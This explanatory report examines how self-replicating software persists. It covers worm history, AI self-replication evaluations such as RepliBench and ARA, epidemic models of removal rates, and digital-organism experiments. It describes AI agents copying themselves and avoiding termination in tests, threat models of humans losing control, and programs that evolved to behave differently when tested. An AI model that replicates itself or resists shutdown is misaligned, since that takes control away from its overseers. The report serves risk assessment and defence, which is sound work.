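# How Little Intelligence Software Needs to Spread, Persist and Resist Removal

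## What it means for software to sustain itself and resist removal

Self-replicating software is any program that makes working copies of itself. In 1971 Bob Thomas, at the American firm BBN, wrote Creeper, which moved between mainframe computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Ray Tomlinson then altered it to leave copies behind, and a second program, Reaper, existed only to delete it. Some later self-replicating programs were much harder to delete. Slammer (2003), which was 376 bytes long, and Conficker (2008) were both still turning up on the internet more than ten years after their release, although neither could reason, plan or learn.

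Researchers who test AI systems for the same ability look for much more. Black, Stickland and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, built their 2025 test suite RepliBench around four skills: obtaining resources, taking a model's files out of its developer's systems, installing a copy on new computers, and keeping it running there for long periods. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, put the threshold for autonomous replication at the ability to carry out tasks that last weeks. It seems odd that a 376-byte program could last a decade while a language model would need to be able to carry out weeks-long tasks. This is partly because people use words like "persist" and "uncontrollable" loosely, but there is also a real question about how little intelligence software needs.

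### Worms, botnets and patches

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help. It usually gets in through a flaw in other software. The maker of that software can fix the flaw with an update, called a patch, but the patch has to be installed on each machine separately. A replicator's host pool is all the machines on which it could run. The pool shrinks as machines are patched and grows as new devices ship with old flaws.

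A botnet is a population of infected machines that can take orders from an operator. The channel that carries those orders often gives the botnet a control point, meaning a server, account, supplier or person whose loss stops the whole population. Police, companies and researchers look for control points when they plan a takedown, an organised attempt to disable a botnet. A worm that runs without an operator may have no control point, in which case people have to remove it from one machine at a time.

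In the early internet, a worm could reach a double-digit percentage of all connected machines within hours, according to the security researcher Chris Rohlf in *AI Replication* (2024). Such outbreaks were common until the 2010s. Rohlf attributes their decline mostly to changes in the worms' environment: patches arrive sooner, defenders detect and block outbreaks in real time, the machines on the internet vary more, and attackers have found quieter or more valuable uses for security flaws. He adds that such worms are still technically possible. An unchanged program could therefore spread widely in one decade and fail in another, which suggests that its intelligence alone isn't enough to predict its survival.

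### Models, weights and agents

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists mostly of numbers. Training sets these numbers, which are called weights. Anyone who has the file of weights and a computer with enough memory can run the model. If the developer lets anyone download the file, the model is called open-weight. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on servers it chooses, and customers send requests to the model over the internet.

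*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the largest models may have more than five trillion weights. They have to run in data centres, where their developers can watch them and switch them off. Small open-weight models have a few billion weights, and no company controls where they run. But even a model of 26 billion weights takes up 52 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, roughly 140 million times as much as the Slammer worm. Slammer needed almost nothing from the machine it landed on, while a language model needs memory and processing power that many machines lack. This partly explains why evaluators care whether an AI system can obtain resources, a skill that classic worms hardly needed.

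An agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can act over many steps. The connecting software, called scaffolding, repeatedly passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results until the task ends. To copy itself fully, an agent has to copy the model as well as the scaffolding, so it matters whether the model is open or closed. For this reason, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested mainly open-weight models in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. A copied agent that relies on a closed model still sends its requests to the developer's server. If OpenAI switched off the server for its model o1, an agent using o1 would stop, along with all its copies. An agent that carries open weights with it doesn't have that weakness, though it may have others. For example, copies that had to download their weights again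 from one public website would depend on that website.

### Lingering, self-sustaining, adapting, resisting

Two quantities describe how a population of copies changes. The removal rate is the share of infected machines that owners or defenders clean, replace or switch off per unit of time. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new copies a copy makes before it is removed.

Suppose that 10,000 machines carry a worm that has stopped spreading, and that their owners clean or replace 5% of the infected machines each month. About 5,400 infected machines remain after one year, and about 460 after five. An observer could truthfully report that the worm was still on the internet after five years, although it had not copied itself in that time. If the worm also infects new machines each month, equal to 4% of the number already infected, R is 0.8 and the population still shrinks, but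 nearly 5,500 infected machines remain after five years.

Both of these hypothetical worms are lingering, meaning they survive only because removal is slow. Conficker, whose numbers dwindled over many years, is a real example. A replicator's age alone is therefore weak evidence of its abilities, since it may depend more on how seldom people replace their computers.

Software is self-sustaining when, without human help, it makes new copies at least as fast as people remove old ones (R ≥ 1). An early internet worm met this condition during the hours when it infected machines faster than people could clean them. It may not have still met it a month later, because R falls as fewer machines are left to infect or as people remove copies faster.

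A single successful copy doesn't establish that a population is self-sustaining. Pan and colleagues define self-replication as an AI system, acting alone, creating a running copy with the same functions on another device that the system can access. The copy must also be able to outlive the original. This definition is demanding, but it covers only one generation and doesn't include a removal rate. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) explain that a population of agents grows only if additions outpace losses, and that agents can drop out because they exhaust their computing budget, lose access to resources, or are detected or shut down. They count only active systems that can help to add more, which excludes files of weights that sit unused on disks.

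Adaptation is a change in the software, made without human help, that lets it survive new hosts or countermeasures. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes tests in which a small model with nine billion weights got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware, which required different set-ups for different devices. Some older malware looked adaptive because its creators kept supplying new variants. At the peak of Stration, a family of email worms from 2006, new variants appeared as often as every 30 minutes, faster than antivirus firms could comfortably keep up with. Infected machines downloaded them from servers the worm's creators controlled, so the adaptation took place on those servers, which were also a control point.

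Software deliberately resists removal when it acts against the removal itself, for instance by making a spare copy when it detects that a shutdown is coming. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which an automated process repeatedly cuts back the services an agent has deployed and the researchers look for self-replication under the threat of termination. Stration switched off security features on the machines it infected, but its programmers had chosen that step in advance. An agent can select such a step on the spot, though the goal may still come from a person, as in one experiment by Pan and colleagues, who instructed the system to avoid termination.

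None of these conditions guarantees another. A worm can sustain itself for years without adapting if vulnerable machines keep appearing. An agent that evades one shutdown command in a laboratory has resisted removal, but its R may still be close to zero. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication in language models, grades replication and persistence on separate scales, a distinction missing from much of the public debate.

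### What "uncontrollable" can mean

Writers on self-replicating AI often infer that humans would lose control of it because it has no central point of control. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes a spreading population of agents that nobody could easily shut down because it has "no single off switch". Zhou and Freeman call a replicator on household devices "challenging to shut down" for the same reason. *The AI Risk Spectrum* goes further, claiming that once an AI replicates reliably, shutting down servers becomes ineffective and humans could permanently lose control.

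Claims that software resists removal vary in strength. They can mean that removal is technically impossible, that it takes too much work, or that it isn't worth doing. Almost no software could be technically impossible to remove, because the owner of an infected machine can wipe it, replace it or unplug it. This is true even when the software has no off switch, but defenders then have to find and clean many machines separately, faster than the remaining copies can reinfect them.

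Programs at the other end survive because nobody minds them much. This is probably common, but their survival is poor evidence of what would happen if somebody tried to remove them.

This report therefore calls software uncontrollable when the people in a position to remove it want it gone but can't gather the money, access or cooperation to reach enough machines in time. From the outside, this looks much like neglect. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether people would successfully remove the software if it did ten times as much damage. If they would, it has survived because of neglect. A decade of survival is good evidence that software is uncontrollable only if someone made a serious effort to remove it during that decade. Whether software is uncontrollable also depends on the time and place. For example, the owners of cheap television boxes might be unable to remove software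 that a government could get rid of by ordering the boxes off the network.

Software becomes a serious concern only when it is too expensive to remove and its growth is self-sustaining. If its population is shrinking, defenders can wait for it to die out, even if cleaning it up this year would be too expensive.

### Intelligence, and why harm is a separate question

"Intelligence" here covers a range of abilities, most of them well short of thought. The simplest is following fixed instructions. In Live Science's *You can't patch your way out of it* (2026), Bob Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy at Lipscomb University, explained that a traditional worm follows a script. It finds the flaw it was written for and replicates, but if the flaw is missing, nothing happens.

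The next level up is trial and error. If copies vary slightly and the more successful variants leave more copies, a population can improve without any copy understanding what it is doing. Repetition can also make up for a lack of skill. A reasoning model is at a higher level because it can take in information about an unfamiliar machine and choose among several courses of action. The experimental AI worm that Hutchins was commenting on used an easily downloaded model of this kind to make decisions that a script would otherwise have fixed in advance.

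A population of agents can succeed even when its individual members often fail. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), the agents that ran on a reasoning model were individually fragile and often failed. The population did better because no single failure stopped it, and the surviving copies could keep returning to difficult targets until one attempt succeeded. The experiment ran on an isolated virtual network, so it is evidence about persistence in attacking and much weaker evidence about persistence under removal. Still, it shows why testing one agent once may understate what many agents can do over many attempts.

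The intelligence a program needs to persist also differs from the intelligence it needs to do harm. Many worms only spread, and use little more than some of their hosts' network capacity. A program that destroys the files on one hospital's computers can do grave damage without ever copying itself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* treats autonomous replication as an existential risk because it could bring a permanent loss of control over AI systems, but how much that loss would matter depends on what the systems can do. *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, a personal post by a researcher at ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, suggests that a system beyond human control could command billions of dollars or improve its own skills in areas such as the design of biological weapons. A replicator could persist without either of these abilities.

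Harm does affect persistence in one way, because people try harder to remove a replicator that breaks things. One that only slightly slows a television box may meet no opposition for years, so the least harmful programs could be among the longest-lived.

### Autonomous replication and adaptation

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment et al., 2023) introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA) for the abilities of language model agents to acquire resources, copy themselves, and adapt to new challenges they encounter in the wild.

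The definition does not specify who starts the process. A criminal might deliberately launch a self-copying agent, or an agent might start copying itself on its own initiative. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* treats these as distinct threats, and an agent capable of ARA could be involved in either.

The ARC Evals researcher's post, which tries to turn ARA into a threshold that a laboratory could test, adds resistance to removal, which isn't among the abilities in the definition. The system would either stay hidden from law enforcement or make itself secure against "even somewhat serious attempts to shut it down". The post says that nobody can check this directly in a laboratory. To meet its threshold, a system therefore has to go from one copy to a few, which the post assumes would scale to many, and needs only to be "plausibly resilient" to opposition. The system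 must also earn more than it spends on its own upkeep and computing, for example through paid work or cybercrime. Slammer would not have met this last requirement, because it never paid for the machines it ran on.

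## Population models: when replicating software dies out and when it stays

The ARC Evals researcher's post assumes that a system able to make a few copies of itself would scale to many. That depends on how fast people remove the copies, and epidemiologists have long studied the same question in diseases. Their simplest model of an infection that people can catch repeatedly also suits software, because an owner who wipes a machine without fixing the flaw that let the software in leaves it open to reinfection.

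### Copies made and copies removed

In a pool of N identical machines, let I be the number that carry a copy of the software. While nearly all the other machines are clean, each copy makes b new copies per day. Each copy is removed at a rate of d per day, so it lasts 1/d days on average and makes R = b/d new copies in that time.

As the infection spreads, some attempts land on machines that already carry a copy. If copies choose their targets at random, a share 1 − I/N of the attempts still reach a clean machine, and the number of infected machines changes each day by

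bI(1 − I/N) − dI.

At the start I/N is almost zero, so the population changes at a rate of about (b − d)I. It grows exponentially if b is larger than d, doubling every ln 2/(b − d) days, and shrinks exponentially if b is smaller. The boundary is at b = d, or R = 1. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2014) calls this boundary the epidemic threshold.

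Above the threshold, growth stops once removals catch up with new copies. Setting b(1 − I/N) equal to d gives a steady infected share of 1 − d/b. Copies keep disappearing at this level, but each makes one successor on average before it goes. The corresponding number of machines, K = N(1 − d/b), is what ecologists call the carrying capacity, the population that an environment can support. Writing r for b − d turns the formula into rI(1 − I/K), the standard equation for a species that grows until it fills its habitat. Here, though, defenders help to set the carrying capacity, since it depends on d.

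Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, two IBM researchers, applied this model to computer viruses in *Directed-Graph Epidemiological Models of Computer Viruses* (1991). They represented machines as points joined by arrows along which a virus could pass. *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks* (2008), by Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, restates Kephart and White's equation, which is the one above with b equal to the infection rate per connection times the average number of connections per machine. A virus could therefore cross the threshold without any change to its code if people began to swap more disks.

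### What a higher removal rate achieves

With b = 0.2 and d = 0.1 per day in a pool of one million machines, R is 2, the early doubling time is about 7 days, and the infection settles at half the pool. Defenders then remove 50,000 copies every day, but the same number of new copies replaces them. The table keeps b at 0.2 and changes only the removal rate.

| Removal rate per day | R | Infected machines at the steady level | Copies removed per day at that level |
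|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| 15% | 1.33 | 250,000 | 37,500 |
| 19% | 1.05 | 50,000 | 9,500 |
| 20% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the removal rate brings R to 1, so the infection cannot persist. Defenders who remove copies faster also eventually have fewer to remove, although finding each one sooner may take more resources.

Eradication can still take a long time. When R is exactly 1, about 13,000 of the 500,000 infected machines are still infected after a year, because the decline slows as the number of infected machines falls. At a removal rate of 30% a day, R is 0.67, and after four months only about one infected machine is left.

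A one-off clean-up does much less than a lasting rise in d. If defenders clean 90% of the infected machines in a single day and then go back to removing 10% a day, the infection regains nine-tenths of its old level in about 44 days. Something similar happened in 1992, when news stories warned that a virus called Michelangelo would destroy data on 6 March. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) reports that people rushed to check their machines and found about three times as many infections by another virus, Stoned, as by Michelangelo. Reported incidents dropped for a few months, partly because people had found infections earlier than usual, and then rose again.

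### Extinction by chance

The equation treats the number of copies as a smooth quantity, which is misleading when there are only a few. Even if R is 2, somebody may remove the first copy before it makes another.

Let q be the chance that one founding copy's whole line eventually dies out. Either somebody removes the founder before it copies itself, which has probability d/(b + d), or it makes a copy first, which has probability b/(b + d). In the second case there are two copies, and both of their lines have to die out, which has probability q². So

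q = d/(b + d) + q² × b/(b + d).

The solutions are q = 1 and q = d/b. When R is above 1, q = d/b applies, so the chance of extinction is 1/R. With n founders that succeed or fail independently, the chance that they all fail is (1/R)ⁿ.

At R = 2, a single founder's line dies out half the time, but the lines of ten founders all die out only about 0.1% of the time. At R = 1.05, the chance of extinction is 95% with one founder and 61% with ten. A population at R = 1.05 would need about 142 founders to be as safe from extinction as one with ten founders at R = 2.

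The post's inference from a few copies to many is therefore reasonable for a replicator with an R of 2, but weak for one barely above the threshold. It also assumes that the copies fail independently. If ten copies share a control point, such as one account at a cloud provider, they can all be lost at once, so their chance of dying out is closer to that of a single copy than to that of ten independent ones.

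Large populations can die out by chance too, but they take far longer. Ganesh, Massoulié and Towsley proved in *The Effect of Network Topology on the Spread of Epidemics* that every outbreak on a finite network eventually ends. Its average lifetime grows only with the logarithm of the number of machines if the infection is weak enough, but exponentially with a power of that number if the infection is strong enough. Chakrabarti and colleagues remark that a strong infection could take as long as the age of the universe to die out, so it is permanent for practical purposes.

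### How long a lingering population can last

Suppose ten million machines carry a program that no longer spreads. Nobody tries to remove it, but the machines last three years on average, and each copy is lost with its machine. With b = 0 and d = 1/3 per year, the expected number of copies left after t years is ten million times e^(−t/3). After six years, about 1.35 million copies remain. The expected number stays above one for about 48 years.

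If R is 0.9 instead of zero, the population shrinks a tenth as fast, at least while most hosts are uninfected. About 8.2 million copies remain after six years, and the population takes 21 years to halve. Someone counting infected machines for a year or two would struggle to tell this population from a self-sustaining one.

These figures assume that owners are equally likely to replace a machine whatever its age. If every machine lasted exactly three years, all ten million copies would be gone after three years. But machines that nobody replaces could keep the program around longer than the formula predicts.

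### How the model fared against real viruses

IBM's researchers could test parts of the model because they had records from several hundred thousand PCs in large companies. Kephart and White's *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?* (1992) defines an incident as a virus entering an organisation from outside, together with all the infections that follow. The average incident infected 3.4 PCs while the companies were first introducing antivirus software, staff training and central reporting, and 1.6 in 1991, when these measures were in place.

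Below the threshold, one founder leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) infected machines, including its own. By this formula, R was roughly 0.7 in the earlier period and 0.4 in the later one. Both estimates are probably slightly low, because IBM also counted incidents in which somebody detected the virus before it infected any PC. Kephart and White concluded that the companies they studied were below the threshold, while several of the same viruses, including Stoned, were above it in the world at large. R therefore depends on both the program and its environment, so the same code can have an R of 0.4 in one place and more than 1 in another.

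The model predicted speed less accurately. White and colleagues found that viruses took months or years to become widespread, and that their growth was much slower than exponential. They attributed this to people swapping software mostly with the same few others. A virus soon runs out of clean machines nearby, even if almost all the world's machines are clean, and its growth can then be roughly linear.

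### Networks with hubs

The viruses were also rarer than the simple model would suggest. In that model, a virus whose infection levels off at 1% of machines must have an R of about 1.01, and one that levels off at 0.1% about 1.001. It would be a strange coincidence if many unrelated viruses all had an R so close to the threshold of 1.

In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani examined 814 computer viruses that the magazine *Virus Bulletin* had tracked between 1996 and 2000. Many disappeared within two months. The survivors then died out at a steady rate, with characteristic lifetimes of about 14 months for two types of virus and six to nine months for a third. They lasted this long even though antivirus software for a new virus usually arrived within days or weeks.

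They thought the explanation lay in the network. On a scale-free network, most machines have few connections but a few hubs have an enormous number. A virus persists only if its infection rate per connection, divided by the removal rate, is above a threshold. A hub's connections make it more likely to catch a virus and also let it infect more machines, so the threshold depends on the average of the squared number of connections as well as on the plain average. It equals ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩, where k is a machine's number of connections and the brackets denote averages.

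For example, suppose that 990 machines have four connections each and ten hubs have 200 each, for an average of about six. If every machine had six connections, the threshold would be about 0.17, but with the hubs it is about 0.014, about a twelfth of that.

On an infinitely large scale-free network, ⟨k²⟩ is infinite and the threshold is zero, so every virus persists, however slowly it spreads. The slow ones infect very few machines. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated a network with an average of six connections per machine. Their formula predicts that a virus with a rate of 0.05 would level off there with about 0.25% of machines infected. On a uniform network with the same average, the virus would have an R of 0.3 and die out. This explains how viruses could be both rare and persistent without requiring a coincidence.

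The biologists Robert May and Alun Lloyd pointed out, however, that real networks are finite, so even the largest hub has a limited number of connections and there is a threshold after all. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani accepted this, but calculated in *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks* (2002) that the threshold can be very low. On one type of scale-free network with 10,000 machines, it was nearly ten times lower than on a uniform network with the same average number of connections.

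According to the trade publication eWeek, Lloyd also objected that their model allowed cleaned machines to catch the virus again. Reinfection affects how long a virus lasts but not whether it can spread. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani note that the threshold is the same when machines become immune, but an outbreak among immunizable machines always dies out unless new vulnerable machines appear.

The threshold also depends on how machines are connected. In *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks*, Eguíluz and Klemm found that a threshold still exists on scale-free networks with high clustering, where a machine's neighbours tend to be connected to one another. They identified such clustering in maps of the internet. Chakrabarti and colleagues derived a more general threshold, equal to one divided by the largest eigenvalue of the network's full table of connections. This eigenvalue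 reflects how well the whole network supports spread. If every machine has k connections, the eigenvalue is k and the threshold is 1/k, which matches Kephart and White's result.

Defenders can also make use of hubs. In the example with ten hubs, protecting only the hubs would raise the threshold from 0.014 to about 0.33 if the connections are random. Defenders rarely know the network that well, so Dezső and Barabási, in *Halting viruses in scale-free networks*, modelled defenders who are only somewhat more likely to cure a well-connected machine. They found that any such bias restores a threshold, while curing machines at random doesn't. Their comparison slightly favours the biased policies, which cure hubs faster without curing any other machine more slowly. But the total number of cures also fell, because fewer machines were infected. *Immunization of complex networks*, also by Pastor-Satorras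 and Vespignani, reports a similar result for permanent protection.

The hub models show that averages can badly overstate how infectious a virus needs to be to persist, but they don't show that real networks have no threshold. They apply best to viruses that travel between people who know each other, such as by email. A worm that tries internet addresses at random isn't confined to anybody's contacts, so the simple model describes it better.

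### Populations that need a minimum size

In all of these models each copy works alone. In a large, clean pool, ten copies produce ten times as many new copies as one, and ten times as many are removed, so R stays the same. Some animals, by contrast, fare worse in small groups. In 1932 the ecologists Allee and Bowen found that goldfish survive longer together than alone. If this disadvantage is strong enough, a species has a minimum viable population, below which it shrinks towards extinction.

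Crawley and Tanaka apply this idea to AI agents that collaborate to gain access to more computers. Their population grows when the chance that a joint attempt succeeds exceeds μ/κ, where μ is the share of agents lost during one attempt and κ is the number of agents each existing one adds after a success. This chance rises with the number of collaborating agents, so the population can have a critical size below which it shrinks. Agents working alone have no critical size, because their chance of success doesn't depend on how many there are.

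In the main example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but need a 20% success rate for their population to grow, and each doubling of the population cuts the chance of failure by about 2.4%. A population of fewer than about 463 agents therefore shrinks, while a larger one grows. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see them die out and might wrongly conclude that 500 would too.

The number 463 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how much collaboration helps agents to add more agents. The closest data that Crawley and Tanaka found were OpenAI's results for groups of one, four and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws. Each doubling of the group size cut failures by 1.7% to 4.7%, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With the rest of the example unchanged, the critical size could be anywhere from about 90 to 1,800. If coordination gets harder as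 the group grows, a population can also be too large to grow. In one version of the model, only populations between about 760 and 2,600 grow.

A more basic problem is that the model assumes a single success lets every agent add new ones. If each success instead yielded a fixed number of computers, a large group would gain fewer per agent than a small one, and a big enough group would shrink. The model also ignores shortages of computers and the possibility that defenders notice large groups more easily. It gives a good reason to test larger groups, but no reason yet to think that present agents are near a critical size.

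### Where intelligence comes in

None of these equations contains a variable for intelligence, so intelligence can affect the outcome only through b, d and the size of the host pool, or through how much collaboration raises b. A simple program that tries 10,000 machines a day and succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has a b of 1. A skilled agent that tries one machine a day and succeeds one time in five has a b of 0.2. If defenders remove 10% of the copies of each per day, R is 10 for the simple program and 2 for the agent.

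The host pool sets the maximum size of the population and may also change b. A program that tries addresses at random succeeds half as often if owners patch half of the vulnerable machines, which halves R. An AI agent's skill therefore has to make up for its smaller pool of suitable machines.

Changes in the computing environment can make viruses decline, as two common ones did in the early 1990s. Stoned spread between PCs on 5.25-inch diskettes, and it declined as manufacturers switched to 3.5-inch drives. Jerusalem faded after 1991 as people adopted Windows, which often failed to start on machines infected with viruses of its kind. Users then removed the virus to get back to work, whether or not they knew it was there. In the model's terms, Stoned lost its host pool and Jerusalem's removal rate rose. White and colleagues, who worked for a company that sold antivirus software, concluded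 that such changes had affected the worldwide prevalence of viruses more than antivirus software had.

The simple model keeps b and d constant, so it leaves out how an intelligent program might do better by adapting to its new environment and how defenders might respond. One way to include defenders' responses is to let the removal rate rise with the infected share. In the earlier example, suppose that d starts at 10% a day and rises by nine percentage points for every 10% of the pool that the program infects. The steady infected share drops from 50% to about 9%, but the program survives, because whenever it becomes rare, the removal rate falls back towards 10% and R returns towards 2. Defenders who react only to large outbreaks can therefore limit a replicator's spread without eliminating it.

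When one infected machine is found, checking the machines around it can raise the removal rate even while the program is still rare, because those machines are the most likely to hold further copies. Kephart and White modeled this response in *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) and suggested that it might explain why viruses infected so few machines in well-protected companies.

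## Experiments with digital organisms that replicate without reasoning

The population models start with a program that already works and calculate how far it spreads. They leave out where its code comes from and how the code could change without a programmer. Researchers have studied both questions using digital organisms, which are short programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for space in a closed world inside a computer. A digital organism can't plan or reason. It runs its instructions, and if those instructions happen to copy it, it becomes more common.

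### Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray built one of the best-known of these worlds, a simulated computer called Tierra. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), Ray described a memory of 60,000 instructions in which each run began with a single hand-written program of 80 instructions. This ancestor could only copy itself. It measured its own length, reserved a block of memory of that size and filled the block one instruction at a time. The copy then began to run on its own. The simulator gave each organism a slice of processor time in turn. Once the organisms filled 80% of the memory, a routine called the reaper began to kill them, generally starting with the oldest and those that made the most errors.

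Ray also made the simulator flip bits at random, about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied and a few more in the background. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. For example, one flipped bit could make a program calculate its length as 45 instructions instead of 80. Its shorter offspring lacked the code for copying, but they could run a neighbour's copying code. When parasites became too common, they ran short of hosts and died off, and the hosts recovered.

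Programs of 79 instructions that resisted the parasites then evolved, followed by a 51-instruction parasite that got around the resistance. Other programs used the parasites' processor time to copy themselves, and drove the parasites extinct. Ray collected more than 29,000 different self-replicating programs over several days of running the system. Some had also become more efficient. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* reports that evolution improved the copying procedure by a factor of 5.75 within a few hours.

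The 51-instruction parasite adapted to a countermeasure without any reasoning. But the countermeasure also arose through random mutation, whereas an antivirus company would study the parasite and respond to it.

### How many copying errors a replicator can survive

Some Tierra populations died out. In two of them, the programs had grown roughly tenfold while the mutation rate stayed the same. Both populations died out shortly after their most common program lengths rose from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. With one error per 1,000 instructions copied, about 92% of the copies of an 80-instruction program are perfect, compared with 37% for a 1,000-instruction program. Another population died out abruptly when Ray raised the mutation rate.

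The chemist Manfred Eigen had described a related limit in 1971, the error threshold, which is the mutation rate above which copying no longer preserves information. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) explains it by comparing how many undamaged offspring different types of organism produce.

Suppose a program makes three copies of itself per generation if all 100 of its instructions are correct, and two if some are damaged but a core of 20 is intact. If each instruction has a chance u of being copied wrongly, the fast version leaves 3(1 − u)¹⁰⁰ undamaged copies per generation and the slow version leaves 2(1 − u)²⁰ copies with an intact core.

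| Errors per instruction copied | Undamaged copies, fast version | Undamaged copies, slow version | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.71 | 1.96 | The fast version persists |
| 0.5% | 1.82 | 1.81 | Almost at the error threshold |
| 1% | 1.10 | 1.64 | Only the slow version persists |
| 4% | 0.05 | 0.88 | Both die out |

The error threshold is a mutation rate of about 0.51%. Above it, the slow version crowds out the fast one, and the population loses the information in the other 80 instructions. The population dies out only above about 3.4%, when even the slow version leaves fewer than one undamaged copy. Bull and colleagues stress that these are separate limits. Ray suggested that the genomes in his dying populations had "melted", but the populations disappeared altogether, so they must have passed the second limit as well.

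A slower program can beat a faster one if it tolerates mutations better. In 2001 Claus Wilke and colleagues tested this in Avida, a simulated world in which each program has its own virtual processor. They evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the pairs, the dominant program from the low-rate population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the one from the high-rate population. Wilke's team then made the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The faster program won at low rates, but in every pair the slower one won once the rate was high enough.

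Caltech, where Wilke worked, described the result as "survival of the flattest". The fast programs were on a high, narrow peak, where most mutations made them much worse, while the slow ones were on a lower, broader peak, where mutations did less harm.

Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, repeated the competitions and mostly reproduced the result under the original conditions. But Wilke's team had used the same starting priorities for processor time in all the contests between a given pair. When Comas and colleagues randomised these priorities, the average mutation rate at which the slower program began to win rose from 1.4 to 2.0 mutations per genome. For one pair it fell from 3.5 to 0.5, and another showed no clear pattern. The advantage of sturdy programs at high mutation rates seems real, but the exact rates at which they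 begin to win are much less reliable. According to *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*, biologists later extended the work to viruses that infect bacteria, which makes the general advantage more credible.

### Replicators from random code

Ray wrote the first replicator himself, and most Avida experiments also begin with a hand-written one. Random searches using Avida's later instruction set have also found replicators, although, according to *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015), Avida's designers had assumed they were too rare to find by chance. *From Entropy to Information* (2015) reports that 58 of one billion random sequences of 15 instructions could replicate, or about one in 17 million. *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (2017) found that some randomly found replicators were much more likely than others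 to take over a population.

In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues looked for replicators that nobody had written or selected. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each, in a language with ten instructions. In each round, they joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program and split the result back into two. Programs could overwrite themselves and their partners, but the researchers set no goal or reward. To detect a replicator taking over, they compressed the whole soup, because many copies of one program compress much better than random bytes.

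Replicators took over in about 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds, and in about 50% when there was no random mutation and the pattern of pairings was fixed. In runs of only 128 rounds, they took over just three times in 1,000, so the starting soup rarely contained a replicator that could quickly succeed. Even a working, hand-written replicator added by the researchers took over within 128 rounds only 22% of the time. Half the time, a lone replicator is the second program in its pair, and the first may destroy it, so it can die out by chance like any population with a single founder.

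Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another, rather than through random mutation. Members of the same Google team have since revised this explanation. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used a detector that tests directly whether a program can keep copying itself over several generations. On average, they had to test about 5 million programs from the soup before finding a replicator, compared with 29 million completely random strings. The number of random strings fell to 450,000 when half of the bytes, on average, were valid instructions, and to 94,000 after a further adjustment that helped programs copy to the right place.

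Random search therefore finds replicators at least as easily as the soup does, if someone chooses a suitable mix of bytes. The soup is still necessary for a takeover, because a program that never interacts with others can't spread. When Knierim and colleagues limited the soup's ability to build longer strings from pieces that programs had already copied, replicators still appeared but no longer took over.

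Whether replicators arise and take over depends heavily on the programming language. In a version of the language Forth where a single byte can copy itself, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw replicators take over in almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, they saw no takeovers. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator they could write was 60 bytes long. They then designed a variant in which 25 bytes were enough, but no replicator arose there either, even after billions of executions. When they put in a hand-written replicator, it often took over quickly, so the difficulty in SUBLEQ was getting the first one. They think the length of the replicator is an important reason, though probably not the only one.

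Replicators also keep changing after they appear. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) ran random 32-byte programs in the machine language of the Z80, a real processor. Programs that could evaluate a given polynomial interacted with others more often, but they still had to copy themselves. The first successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying, and the number of solved problems fell as they spread. More compact replicators, which copied a whole block of memory with a single instruction, later displaced them and had bytes left for mathematics. Averages over 100 runs showed the same change without the mathematical tasks, but more slowly. The compact replicators survived mutations better, and in this way they resemble the sturdy programs in Avida.

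In another version of the experiment, Cicala and colleagues penalised programs for using many steps to solve their problem. The programs evolved to save steps by behaving differently during the test than when they met other programs. Selection produced this difference without any program needing to understand that it was being tested.

### Do computer viruses evolve?

Eighty instructions are enough for evolution in Tierra, yet ordinary computer viruses don't evolve in the same way. The computer scientist Eugene Spafford considered why in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (1994), as part of a comparison of viruses with nine properties that other researchers had associated with life.

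Computer viruses meet several of the criteria for life. They store a description of themselves, interact with their environment, keep working on many different machines and grow in number. Spafford was less convinced that they reproduce themselves, because the computer does the copying, much as a factory might follow a blueprint. He also denied that they have a metabolism, since the computer would use the same energy running a game. But both objections apply equally to the organisms in Tierra, so they can't explain why those organisms evolve and viruses don't.

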